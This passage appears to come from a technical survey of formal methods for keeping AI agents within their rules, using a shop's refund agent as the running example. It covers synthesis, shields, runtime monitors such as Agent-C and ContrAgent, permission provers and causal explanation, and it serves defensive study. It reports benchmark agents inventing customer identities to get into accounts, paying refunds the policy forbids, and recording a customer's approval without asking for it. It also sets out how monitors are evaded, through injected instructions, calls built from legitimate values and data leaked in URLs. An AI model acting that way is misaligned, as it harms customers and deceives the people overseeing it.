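Two changes prevent this. The safety rule must hold unconditionally, and the assumption must be one that the agent cannot make false. With a label "asked" for the steps at which the agent asks for identification, the specification becomes

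G(refunded → verified) ∧ ((G F asked → F verified) → F refunded)

The assumption in the inner brackets is that if the agent keeps asking forever, some check passes. An agent that stops asking makes the assumption true and then owes the customer a refund. The agent can therefore satisfy the specification only by asking until a check passes and then paying. If the customer is an impostor who never passes, the agent asks forever. If the shop also requires every request to end, the specification is unrealizable again, because the agent would have to give up on some customers, and closing their requests would make the assumption true, so it would owe them refunds.

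### What synthesis costs

Synthesis from LTL takes less computation than synthesis from the logic that Büchi and Landweber used, but it still takes a lot. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. A formula of length n can require a Büchi automaton with about 2ⁿ states, and making it deterministic can increase the number of states to about 2^(2ⁿ). That is about four billion states for n = 5, and a 309-digit number for n = 10. Model checking involves only the first of these exponential increases.

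One way to reduce the cost is to restrict the language. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a fragment called GR(1), in which a specification consists of starting conditions, rules about single steps, and one implication between things that must happen infinitely often:

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

The time needed is polynomial in the number of positions, and the tool can skip the difficult determinisation step. The repaired refund specification fits this form, with "verified or not asked" as the assumption and "refunded" as the goal, because a refund stays recorded once the agent has made it. However, each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of positions, so thirty variables give about a billion.

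The shop could use LTLf for conversations that end. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi showed in 2015 that LTLf synthesis is also complete for doubly exponential time. It is simpler in practice because automata on finite traces are much easier to make deterministic and the game only requires reaching an accepting state.

Worst-case complexity is a poor predictor of how hard synthesis is for the specifications that engineers write. The reactive synthesis competition SYNTCOMP tests tools on a public collection, which had 1,586 LTL problems in 2025. Each tool gets 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per problem. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) compares the two best tools, ltlsynt and SemML, with language models that write a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. A model checker checks each circuit against the specification, and if it finds a counterexample, the language model tries again.

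| Method | Problems solved, out of 1,586 |
|---|---|
| SemML | 1,295 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first try | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after up to two counterexamples | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5, first try | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two counterexamples | 1,467 |

For an unrealizable specification, the language model has to write the environment's winning strategy, which the model checker can test in the same way. Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-try solutions, 752 were such strategies. The comparison is not quite fair to the older tools, because the language models ran at their highest reasoning settings and were not limited to the competition's hardware. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems.

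A circuit that passes the model checker has the same guarantee as one that ltlsynt constructs. But if the language model finds no such circuit, the specification may still be realizable, whereas a complete algorithm with enough time and memory always determines whether it is.

### Synthesis under chance

The customer in Church's game does whatever is worst for the agent. If the shop knows how often checks pass, it can treat the customer as a source of chance instead and model the conversation as a Markov decision process. Synthesis then means finding the policy (the usual word for a strategy in this setting) with the highest probability of satisfying φ. When φ requires the agent to reach a goal, the best probability V(s) from a state s outside the goal obeys

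V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where V is 1 at the goal. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the tool computes the smallest solution. For other LTL formulas, the tool first combines the model with a deterministic automaton, as in the game.

Suppose that a genuine customer passes each check with probability 0.9. No agent can guarantee this customer a refund against every possible sequence of check results, but an agent that asks until a check passes will pay with probability 1, because an endless series of failures has probability 0. The same policy would also pay every persistent impostor in the end. The shop allows an impostor a probability of at most 0.02, and the agent cannot see which kind of customer it is dealing with, so one limit on attempts has to serve both:

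| Attempts allowed | Genuine customer refunded | Impostor refunded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.0297 |

Two attempts is the best fixed limit, but a randomised policy does slightly better. If the agent gives a third attempt to a random 1% of the customers who have failed twice, the impostor's probability stays just below 0.02 and the genuine customer's rises to 0.99009. When a specification contains several bounds on probability, the best policy often has to randomise in this way. Such a policy is hard to justify to the people it affects, because a customer who got two attempts would probably not be satisfied to learn that somebody else was given a third at random.

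### Customers with goals of their own

The shop often has no reliable probabilities but knows roughly what its customers want. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) notes that the goals of people and complex robots are often easier to identify than their detailed behaviour. In rational synthesis, the system announces a strategy and sticks to it, and the other players respond in their own interest. The specification has to hold for every rational response but need not hold for irrational ones.

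Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin use two definitions of "rational". Independent players respond rationally if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone:

costᵢ(σ) ≤ costᵢ(σ with τᵢ in place of σᵢ), for every player i except the system and every alternative τᵢ

A player's cost is the total weight of the steps taken to reach that player's target, or infinite if the player never reaches it. If the players cooperate as one party with several goals, their response is rational when it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

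Suppose a customer has valid credentials and wants a refund. The shop announces that the agent will ask for credentials until a check passes and then pay. Every rational response includes showing the credentials at some point, so F refunded holds without a separate assumption that the customer will show them. Closing requests at once is no longer a solution, because every rational outcome must include the refund.

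The customer can respond only to a strategy they know, so a shop that keeps its rules secret cannot rely on the responses it has calculated. In this setting, the guarantee therefore requires some transparency. The guarantee also does not hold if the customer is playing a prank or gives up halfway.

The problem's computational difficulty depends on the number of other players. For weighted costs and Nash equilibria, Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete with one other player. With two or more, any algorithm would need at least exponential time in the worst case, and nobody knows whether one exists.

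### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. Neither the training nor the finished policy comes with a safety guarantee. A shield adds one by blocking unsafe actions. To build it, a tool solves the safety game on a model of the environment and keeps every safe move, whereas full synthesis would keep only one. For the refund rule, the shield allows "ask" and "close" before verification and "refund" and "close" after it. The learning agent can choose any allowed action without affecting the safety proof.

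*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to attach a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can disrupt learning if the agent credits the reward to the action it chose instead of the replacement.

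Some environments are too uncertain for an absolute guarantee, and there the shield uses probabilities. In the definition by Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

and the shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows only the least risky ones.

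Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind pushes it off course. They used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, and lower thresholds led to fewer crashes in training. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly a long way round a building, which reduced its reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it learned faster and earned more than without a shield, probably because it wasted less time on routes that end in a wall. In an experiment by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to get past an opponent on patrol. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded one got caught throughout training.

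A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that takes four steps under an overall risk limit of 0.1, choosing at each step between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. At every step, taking the risky action and then only safe ones would carry a risk of 0.1 from that point on, so the shield allows the risky action all four times. If the agent takes it each time, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

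Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can solve this problem completely. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield both enforces the limit and leaves every safe policy alone. To adapt their counterexample to the refund agent, suppose that half of all impostors write by chat and half by email, and that the shop allows an impostor a refund with probability at most 0.5. A policy that pays every impostor who uses chat and none who uses email is just within the limit, and so is a policy that does the reverse. A policy that pays both groups exceeds it. When the agent is about to pay an impostor in a chat, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done with an email. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the policy that pays only chat users. If it allows the payment, it has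 to block payments by email to enforce the limit, which interferes with the policy that pays only email users.

Heck and colleagues therefore give up some of the agent's freedom to keep the guarantee. Their online shield starts with only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits more of the choices the agent has attempted, provided that the worst policy it allows stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, an unshielded agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. An older type of shield, with a threshold per action, left this figure unchanged. The online shield reduced it to 0.010 and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices. In a slippery corridor with a limit of 0.1, a classical shield that tolerates no avoidable risk allowed 2% of the choices, while the online shield allowed 20%.

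All of these guarantees depend on the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on shielding, calls the need for a model the method's main downside, although its shielded agents always performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The software must also translate the agent's observations into states of the model, and users of Pranger and Könighofer's tool normally write this translation by hand. If the translation marks an unverified customer as verified, even a correct shield will allow the refund.

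The shield must also have a safe action available in every state. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to verify this in advance, even for requirements that depend on the past, such as not going round in circles. A shield for the refund rule does not stop an agent from asking for identification forever unless the shop adds the 30-step deadline. With the deadline, if the customer is still unverified at the last step, the shield allows the agent only to close the request.

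### Correct by construction or checked afterwards

The lecture course *Reactive Synthesis* argues for synthesis by asking why engineers who can verify a system don't go directly from the specification to a correct one. One reason is that synthesis takes a lot of computation, and another is that it needs a much more complete specification. A person who writes a refund agent by hand includes much behaviour that nobody specified, such as paying customers who qualify, so verification only has to cover the few most important rules. Synthesis works from the specification alone, so the resulting agent may violate any requirement that the specification omits.

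For an agent like this one, synthesis is probably most useful for finding conflicts between requirements before anyone writes code and for building a shield that enforces two or three of those requirements. Even the agent that closes every request was useful, because it exposed a missing requirement that verifying a sensible handwritten agent would not have revealed.

Language models let people skip writing formulas, but this weakens the guarantee. In another experiment in *Natural Synthesis*, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 57 plain-English descriptions into formal specifications and then wrote circuits for them. On average, 33.7 circuits satisfied Gemini's specification, but only 25.7 of these also passed a check against the correct one. The other eight were proved to satisfy a formula that may not have matched the description.

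Synthesised strategies can also be hard to read. The finished refund strategy fits in a table of five rows, but a strategy with one entry per position can need millions of rows. One competition problem requires a circuit that signals when all 27 clients have finished. The circuit must track which clients have finished, and there are 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible combinations. The Verilog solution printed in *Natural Synthesis* stores the current combination in a 27-bit register and is 18 lines long. An engineer can read it in a minute, which is a practical advantage of having a language model write the program.

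Shields have the same problem, because they are usually large lookup tables. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) convert them into decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests, such as whether the next car is less than 10 metres away. The top-level tree classifies the situation as safe, critical (only some actions are safe), dangerous (no action is safe enough) or already unsafe. A second tree for that class of situation gives the permitted actions. The shield for a car on a three-lane motorway had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the top-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged 45.

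If a user asks why the shield blocked an action, the tool shows the most likely ways the action could end badly. In a grid world with slippery ice, for example, the shield blocked a step north, and the tool showed a set of paths into holes with a total probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075. The trees stay small partly because people supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured readability by the number of nodes and have not yet tested the trees with users. The trees explain only the shield, so a user can find out why it stopped the car from changing lanes, but not why the learned policy selected that action.

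## Enforcing requirements while a language-model agent runs

A language model acts through tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text, such as a request to refund order 1047, that ordinary software reads and carries out. The model chooses each call after reading the customer's latest message and the results of earlier calls, so there is no finished plan to verify before the conversation starts. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of safeguards for such agents and report that methods for checking plans in advance need a finite workflow drawn up beforehand, while most deployed agents plan as they go.

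Engineers can still prove a narrower claim, that the system never executes a tool call that violates a given formula. To make this true, they put a monitor between the language model and the tools to check each call against the specification before the call takes effect. The proof is about the monitor, which can be a few lines of code, and it holds whatever the language model requests. Unlike a shield, which sits in the same place but needs a model of the environment to look ahead, a monitor needs only the specification and the events so far.

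### A monitor for the refund rule

The formula ¬refund W verified forbids refunds until an identity check has passed. Its monitor is an automaton that starts in the state "unverified":

| State | Event | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | An identity check fails | Record it | Unverified |
| Unverified | An identity check passes | Record it | Verified |
| Unverified | The agent requests a refund | Reject | Unverified |
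| Verified | The agent requests a refund | Execute | Verified |
| Either | The agent requests anything else | Execute | No change |

The monitor can enter the state "verified" only through a passed check, and it executes refunds only in that state. This proves that every executed refund comes after a passed check, however long the conversation is and whatever the language model requests.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which builds such monitors from formulas in LTLf, the version of temporal logic for finite traces. After each event, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy, without constructing the whole automaton. The work per event therefore doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. In one test, the check took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

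The automaton in the table records that somebody passed a check, but not who, so a customer could verify their own identity and then ask for a refund on a neighbour's order. To prevent this, the monitor has to compare values from different calls.

### Why blocking cannot enforce liveness

A monitor can enforce a safety property by rejecting the event that would violate it, if that event is one of the agent's calls. No finite run violates the liveness requirement "every request ends in a refund or a closure", so there is never an event for the monitor to reject. Stopping the run would only leave the request open for ever.

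During an unfinished run, ContrAgent classifies each formula as permanently true, permanently false, true for now or false for now. If every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation, for example, the formula is false for now after a refund and becomes true for now when the agent sends the confirmation. ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a formula permanently false. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of anything still outstanding. If the agent does nothing, ContrAgent records a failure, so it detects this kind of violation but does not prevent it.

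A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but blocking calls is not enough to enforce it either. If an open request has to end within an hour, the violation happens when the hour runs out, and there is no call to reject. The monitor would have to close the request itself, so the shop would have to give it the power to do that.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that can compare values across calls. It keeps a trace of each call's tool, input and output, along with selected facts from the shop's database just before the call. Developers write rules with five predicates. Forall and Exists concern single calls, while Before, After and Seq relate two calls.

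Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic. Let Tₜ be the tool called at moment t, xₜ its input and yₜ its output. A Before rule for the refund agent becomes

∀t (Tₜ = refund → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ Tₜ′ = verify ∧ yₜ′ = owner(xₜ)))

Before every refund, an identity check must have returned the owner of the order being refunded. If a customer verifies their own identity and then asks for a neighbour's refund, the request now fails this test.

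When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace and writes the result as a formula.
3. It asks the SMT solver Z3 whether this formula and the rules are satisfiable together, that is, whether the run can still continue in some way that obeys every rule.
4. If so, it executes the call. If not, it discards the call and has the language model generate another.

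Requiring every continuation to obey the rules would be too strict, because it would forbid an agent from opening a file just because it might never close it. The test does have a gap, because rules can be satisfiable without being realizable. Suppose the agent must send a receipt after every refund, but only to an address that the customer has confirmed. Agent-C allows the refund because the customer might confirm an address later. If the customer never does, Agent-C can only mark the run as having ended in error. Rules that depend only on past events, such as the earlier refund rule, don't have this problem.

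If the language model's weights are public, Agent-C can replace a rejected call by going back to the start of the call and choosing different tokens. Commercial providers don't give it that access, so with their models it has to send the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it executes a dummy call that records an error message for the language model to read. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeys the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the extended trace can still be completed in a way that obeys them. They do not prove that Agent-C will find a useful call, and their proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

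### Results on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays customers of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks) and the agent has to follow a written policy. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 77.4% of the time without Agent-C and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. Without it, Sonnet followed the policy in 93.0% of the ordinary shop tasks but only 23.5% of the adversarial ones. In one adversarial task, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order, and Sonnet tried to make the payment. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to an employee.

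The theorem already predicts the 100%, as long as the code is correct and its assumptions hold. Task completion is more informative, since a guard could easily have reduced it:

| Ordinary tasks | Completed within the policy, unguarded | Completed within the policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
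| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gains are small, and Sonnet's in the airline tasks is less than one task in fifty, but there is no sign of a loss. The theorem also applies to newer language models that are stronger than both, though they may need correcting less often.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards on three smaller language models from the Qwen3 family. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the English-language policy. Average conformance was 38% with no guard, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools, so it could not have expressed a rule about who owns an order.

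Agent-C slowed the agent down. With the largest Qwen3 model, an average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard. DynaGuard took 494 seconds and needed more memory, because it runs a second language model.

### Does blocking stop agents from finishing?

Dantas and colleagues review a study with a much less encouraging result, also from τ-bench. A verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their collection. They conclude that a blocked agent will look for another unsafe way to proceed, so making each action safe does not ensure that the task is completed safely.

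The study's own figures do not support that explanation very well. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with and without a verifier that had been given the policy:

| Tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
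| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one improved it slightly in three of the four settings. Agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

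Most of the unsafe runs involved made-up identifiers. In one, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test database accepted this, and the agent got into an account. That agent had no verifier, so it cannot have made up the name in response to being blocked. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of its shop runs, which is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94% of violations. The verifier probably stopped the violations it could detect but not the made-up identifiers.

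The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, and could not reliably tell whether an identifier had come from the customer or been invented. Agent-C uses a solver and looks up the owner of the order, so an invented identifier normally fails when the agent tries to open somebody else's order. But a lucky guess would pass, because Agent-C's rule does not check where the identifier came from. Sah and colleagues would count that run as unsafe, while Kamath and colleagues would count it as compliant. Part of the difference between 5% and 80% therefore comes from how runs are scored.

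Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's better completion rate to its replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. The results for Qwen3-8B, the smallest language model that Kamath and colleagues tested, suggest that replacement helps but that most of the improvement comes from rejecting calls by exact rules. The model completed 11% of the ordinary shop tasks within the policy when unguarded and 29% with AgentSpec, which only rejected calls and returned an error message. Agent-C raised this to 37% when it had to resend the whole prompt and to 42% when it could go back and choose different tokens.

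An agent needs to be able to use the rejection. Sah and colleagues found that, among runs with a verifier that had a rejected or failed call, between 6% and 26% still ended in a completed task. They suggest that verifiers should tell the agent how to recover. They also propose a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session. Dantas and colleagues found no system that does this.

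### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from the literature with GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use to rate evidence. They rated two claims "moderate". One is that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time. They rated the other seven "very low", meaning that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. These seven include the 100% conformance of systems like Agent-C and the finding about blocked agents. Claims got this rating usually because they rested on one or two studies, in a narrow setting, with weaknesses in the testing.

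These grades apply to measurements. The theorem about Agent-C is either proved or not, so more experiments would not make it more certain, though they could show how often its assumptions hold in a real shop. A repeat of the review's search found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

### Contracts between an agent and its environment

ContrAgent provides more evidence on whether blocking an agent's calls prevents it from completing its task. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For instance, the assumption might be that the shop's policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption, not a violation by the agent. When the monitor rejects a call, it also reports which rule the call broke and, where possible,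 the step the agent should take first, such as calling the policy service before issuing a refund.

Xiao and colleagues tested it with a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
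| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure added to the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

A guard can block a lot of permitted work, but how much depends on the guard. The language-model judge refused a great deal that the procedure allowed, while exact rules refused very little of it. With a weaker language model, the prompt's success rate at refusing forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. The test suits ContrAgent because the benchmark already states its procedures as structured constraints, from which the rules could be compiled. A shop with a ten-page policy in English would first have to translate it, which can introduce errors.

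Xiao and colleagues also show how much a count of "safe and complete" tasks depends on the list of rules. They checked recorded runs of Claude 3.7 on a newer version of τ-bench and found no task that it completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly every run had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks that met the standard was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three groups of tasks.

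Another approach is to warn instead of block. ProbGuard learns a probabilistic model from an agent's past runs and raises an alarm when a violation becomes likely. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in simulated household tasks, while the agent still completed 80% of them. The shop would have to accept the remaining violations, so this approach is better suited to requirements that nobody can state exactly.

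### Proofs about permissions

Monitors check each call against earlier ones. A permission policy is simpler because it applies to each request separately, specifying which program may contact which address and what it may do there. Because these rules don't depend on earlier requests, a solver can examine the whole policy before the agent starts. Cloud companies did this before language-model agents existed. Byron Cook's group at Amazon Web Services built the foundations of IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that analyses access policies (Software Engineering Daily, 2026).

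NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the outside. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks every outgoing request and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent. A separate component, the Policy Prover, verifies which permissions a policy grants.

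*feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026) lists two questions that the prover answers with Z3. The first is whether data can leave the sandbox, which the prover checks by looking for routes from files the agent can read to outgoing channels it can write to. The second is whether the agent can write somewhere despite a policy meant to be read-only.

A simplified example shows what such a query proves. Let r be a request with a host, a method and a path, and let Allow(r) be true if the policy permits it. The refund agent should be able to read orders but not change them. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

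Allow(r) ∧ host(r) = orders ∧ method(r) ≠ GET

GET is the usual method for reading. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the policy permits no requests other than GET to the order system. If somebody then adds a rule allowing all traffic to that host, because an update needed it, the formula becomes satisfiable and the solver returns an example, such as a request to delete an order.

The same technique can compare two policies. According to NVIDIA, an agent in OpenShell that reaches a limit can propose a policy change, and a person makes the final decision. A solver could help that person by searching for a request r that the new policy allows and the old one does not, written Allow_new(r) ∧ ¬Allow_old(r). If no such request exists, the change allows no new requests.

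The policy in the example considers one request at a time, so it cannot express "verify before refund", and the proof cannot cover that rule. The proof also assumes that each method does only what it is meant to do. A badly designed order system might delete a record in response to a GET request, and an agent can send private data to an outside server by putting the data in the URL it requests. If the agent may read orders and write to customers, data can leave the system. The prover can list the routes, but somebody has to decide which of them are acceptable.

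### How enforcement fails

A monitor cannot prevent harm that does not pass through it. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 language models, in which instructions were hidden in an email or a search result. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others affected its written answer. Similarly, no rule about tool calls would stop the refund agent from falsely promising a refund. In the other 18% of missed attacks, the harmful call contained only legitimate values, so it broke no rule.

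The monitor can also receive incorrect information. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events correctly, and Agent-C relies on the database. Some information comes from the language model itself. The τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit approval for certain actions, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records this approval in the trace. An agent that called the tool without asking the customer would satisfy the rule and still have 100% conformance.

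Enforcement may fail because no rule covers a violation. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, and their rules caught 75% of them. Correcting the most influential reading, that of whether the agent's main action had succeeded, raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining quarter to violations that no rule covered.

A series of permitted calls can do harm that no single call does. Xiao and colleagues constructed four examples, including a third transfer where the limit is two and a message sent without renewed approval after the agent had read untrusted text. A guard that judges one call at a time missed all four, while ContrAgent caught them because its rules cover the whole run. However, if the refund agent's monitor starts afresh with each conversation, it cannot stop a customer from collecting a refund for the same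 order in several conversations. To prevent this, the shop has to keep the record of refunds outside the conversation, where every copy of the monitor can read it.

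## Explaining an agent's behaviour with formal methods

A shop that has proved that its agent follows the refund rule may still be unable to tell a refused customer why the agent refused, or a manager why an earlier version paid a stranger. Verification does produce a counterexample when a requirement is violated, and some tools return a certificate that another program can check when it is satisfied. For the guarded refund model, the invariant "the current state is not s3" is a sufficient certificate, because it is true at the start and no step from any other state leads to s3.

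This evidence shows that the verdict is right but gives only a rudimentary understanding of why the system behaves as it does, as Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*. Most of the steps in a long counterexample may have nothing to do with the violation. A tool needs a definition of "cause" to find the steps that matter.

### Which step caused the violation

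An event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have broken it without her throw. The obvious definition of causation, that A caused B if B would not have happened without A, therefore fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause.

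Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. A setting X = x is a cause of an outcome φ under three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. Some other value of X would have prevented φ, possibly after a change to other variables that would not have prevented φ by itself.
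3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.

Suzy's throw is a cause because it would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown. The same reasoning seems to make Billy's throw a cause too, unless the modeller adds variables that record which rock hit first. With these variables, a further clause in the second condition, meant to protect the actual course of events, rules out Billy's throw. As Chockler notes, what counts as a cause therefore depends partly on the model.

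In the refund agent's run s0, s3, the agent made one choice, to refund in s0. If it had closed the request instead, the run would have ended in s4 without a violation, so the refund is a cause. A slightly longer run is less clear. In s0, s0, s3, the agent asks for identification, the customer shows invalid credentials, and the agent pays anyway. Three different changes would have prevented the violation:

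- The agent could have closed the request instead of paying.
- The customer could have shown valid credentials, and the same refund would then have been proper.
- The agent could have closed the request at the start instead of asking for identification.

All three events are causes, including the request for identification, which the shop wanted. Under the definition, a cause is an event that made a difference, so the shop needs its own rules to decide which of these events was a fault. The missing guard, a design error, is not listed as a cause because the model has no variable for it. If the modeller adds one, the missing guard becomes a cause too.

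In 2012 Ilan Beer and colleagues applied the definition to counterexamples. They treat the truth value of each label at each moment of the trace as a variable. The run s0, s3 has the trace ∅, {refunded}. Making "refunded" false or "verified" true at moment 1 removes the violation, but no single change at moment 0 does. IBM's verification platform RuleBase puts red dots on a diagram of the trace to mark the values that cause the violation. The method needs only the formula and the trace, so the size of the model doesn't slow it down. Computing the exact causes would take too long for interactive use, so the tool approximates them, and Chockler reports that the results are correct for all but contrived examples.

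The dots show an engineer which part of a complicated formula failed, but changing a value they mark may not produce a trace the agent could have followed. For example, changing "verified" at moment 1 produces the trace ∅, {verified, refunded}, which no run of the model has because verification and refund take two steps.

Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, compare only runs that the system can produce. Visiting a set of states caused a bad outcome if the most similar runs that avoid those states also avoid the outcome. In their example, a driver leaves a motorway at exit B, drives straight east through a town and gets stuck in a jam on access road B. Taking exit B was a cause because the two most similar routes that avoid it, which use exit A or C and then go straight east, both miss the jam. It was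 a cause even though it was not necessary, since other routes through the town also lead to the jam. An algorithm can check such causes in polynomial time for three measures of similarity, but the choice of measure can change the answer.

### Dividing responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a cause decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has responsibility 1 for the win. If the result is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. If the shop pays when either of two identity checks passes, and both wrongly pass an impostor, each check has responsibility 1/2 for the payment.

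Definitions differ on such cases. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers a version of the story in which both rocks hit the bottle. In that version, only the two throws together are a cause. The survey by Baier and colleagues describes a game-based measure that gives Suzy and Billy half the responsibility each, even when Suzy's rock arrives first, because both acted in the same way on the same information.

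*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method for measuring how responsible each state is for a violation. It applies only to violating runs that always leave a given state by the same step, so it covers s0, s3 but not s0, s0, s3. The method determines which groups of states could have prevented the violation by choosing differently. It assumes that states on the run but outside the group repeat what they did. For states the run never visited, the optimistic version assumes that they would have helped prevent the violation, and the pessimistic version assumes that they would have helped cause it. A state's responsibility is its Shapley value, a concept from economics for dividing a shared profit. Here it is the probability that, when states join the group one at a time in random order, the group first becomes able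 to prevent the violation when that state joins.

Suppose a language model can either request a refund or pass the case to an employee. The payment code can execute or reject a request, and the employee can pay or refuse. In the run under investigation, the language model requested a refund for an unverified customer and the payment code executed the request.

| Point of decision | Optimistic responsibility | Pessimistic responsibility |
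|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1/2 | 1/6 |
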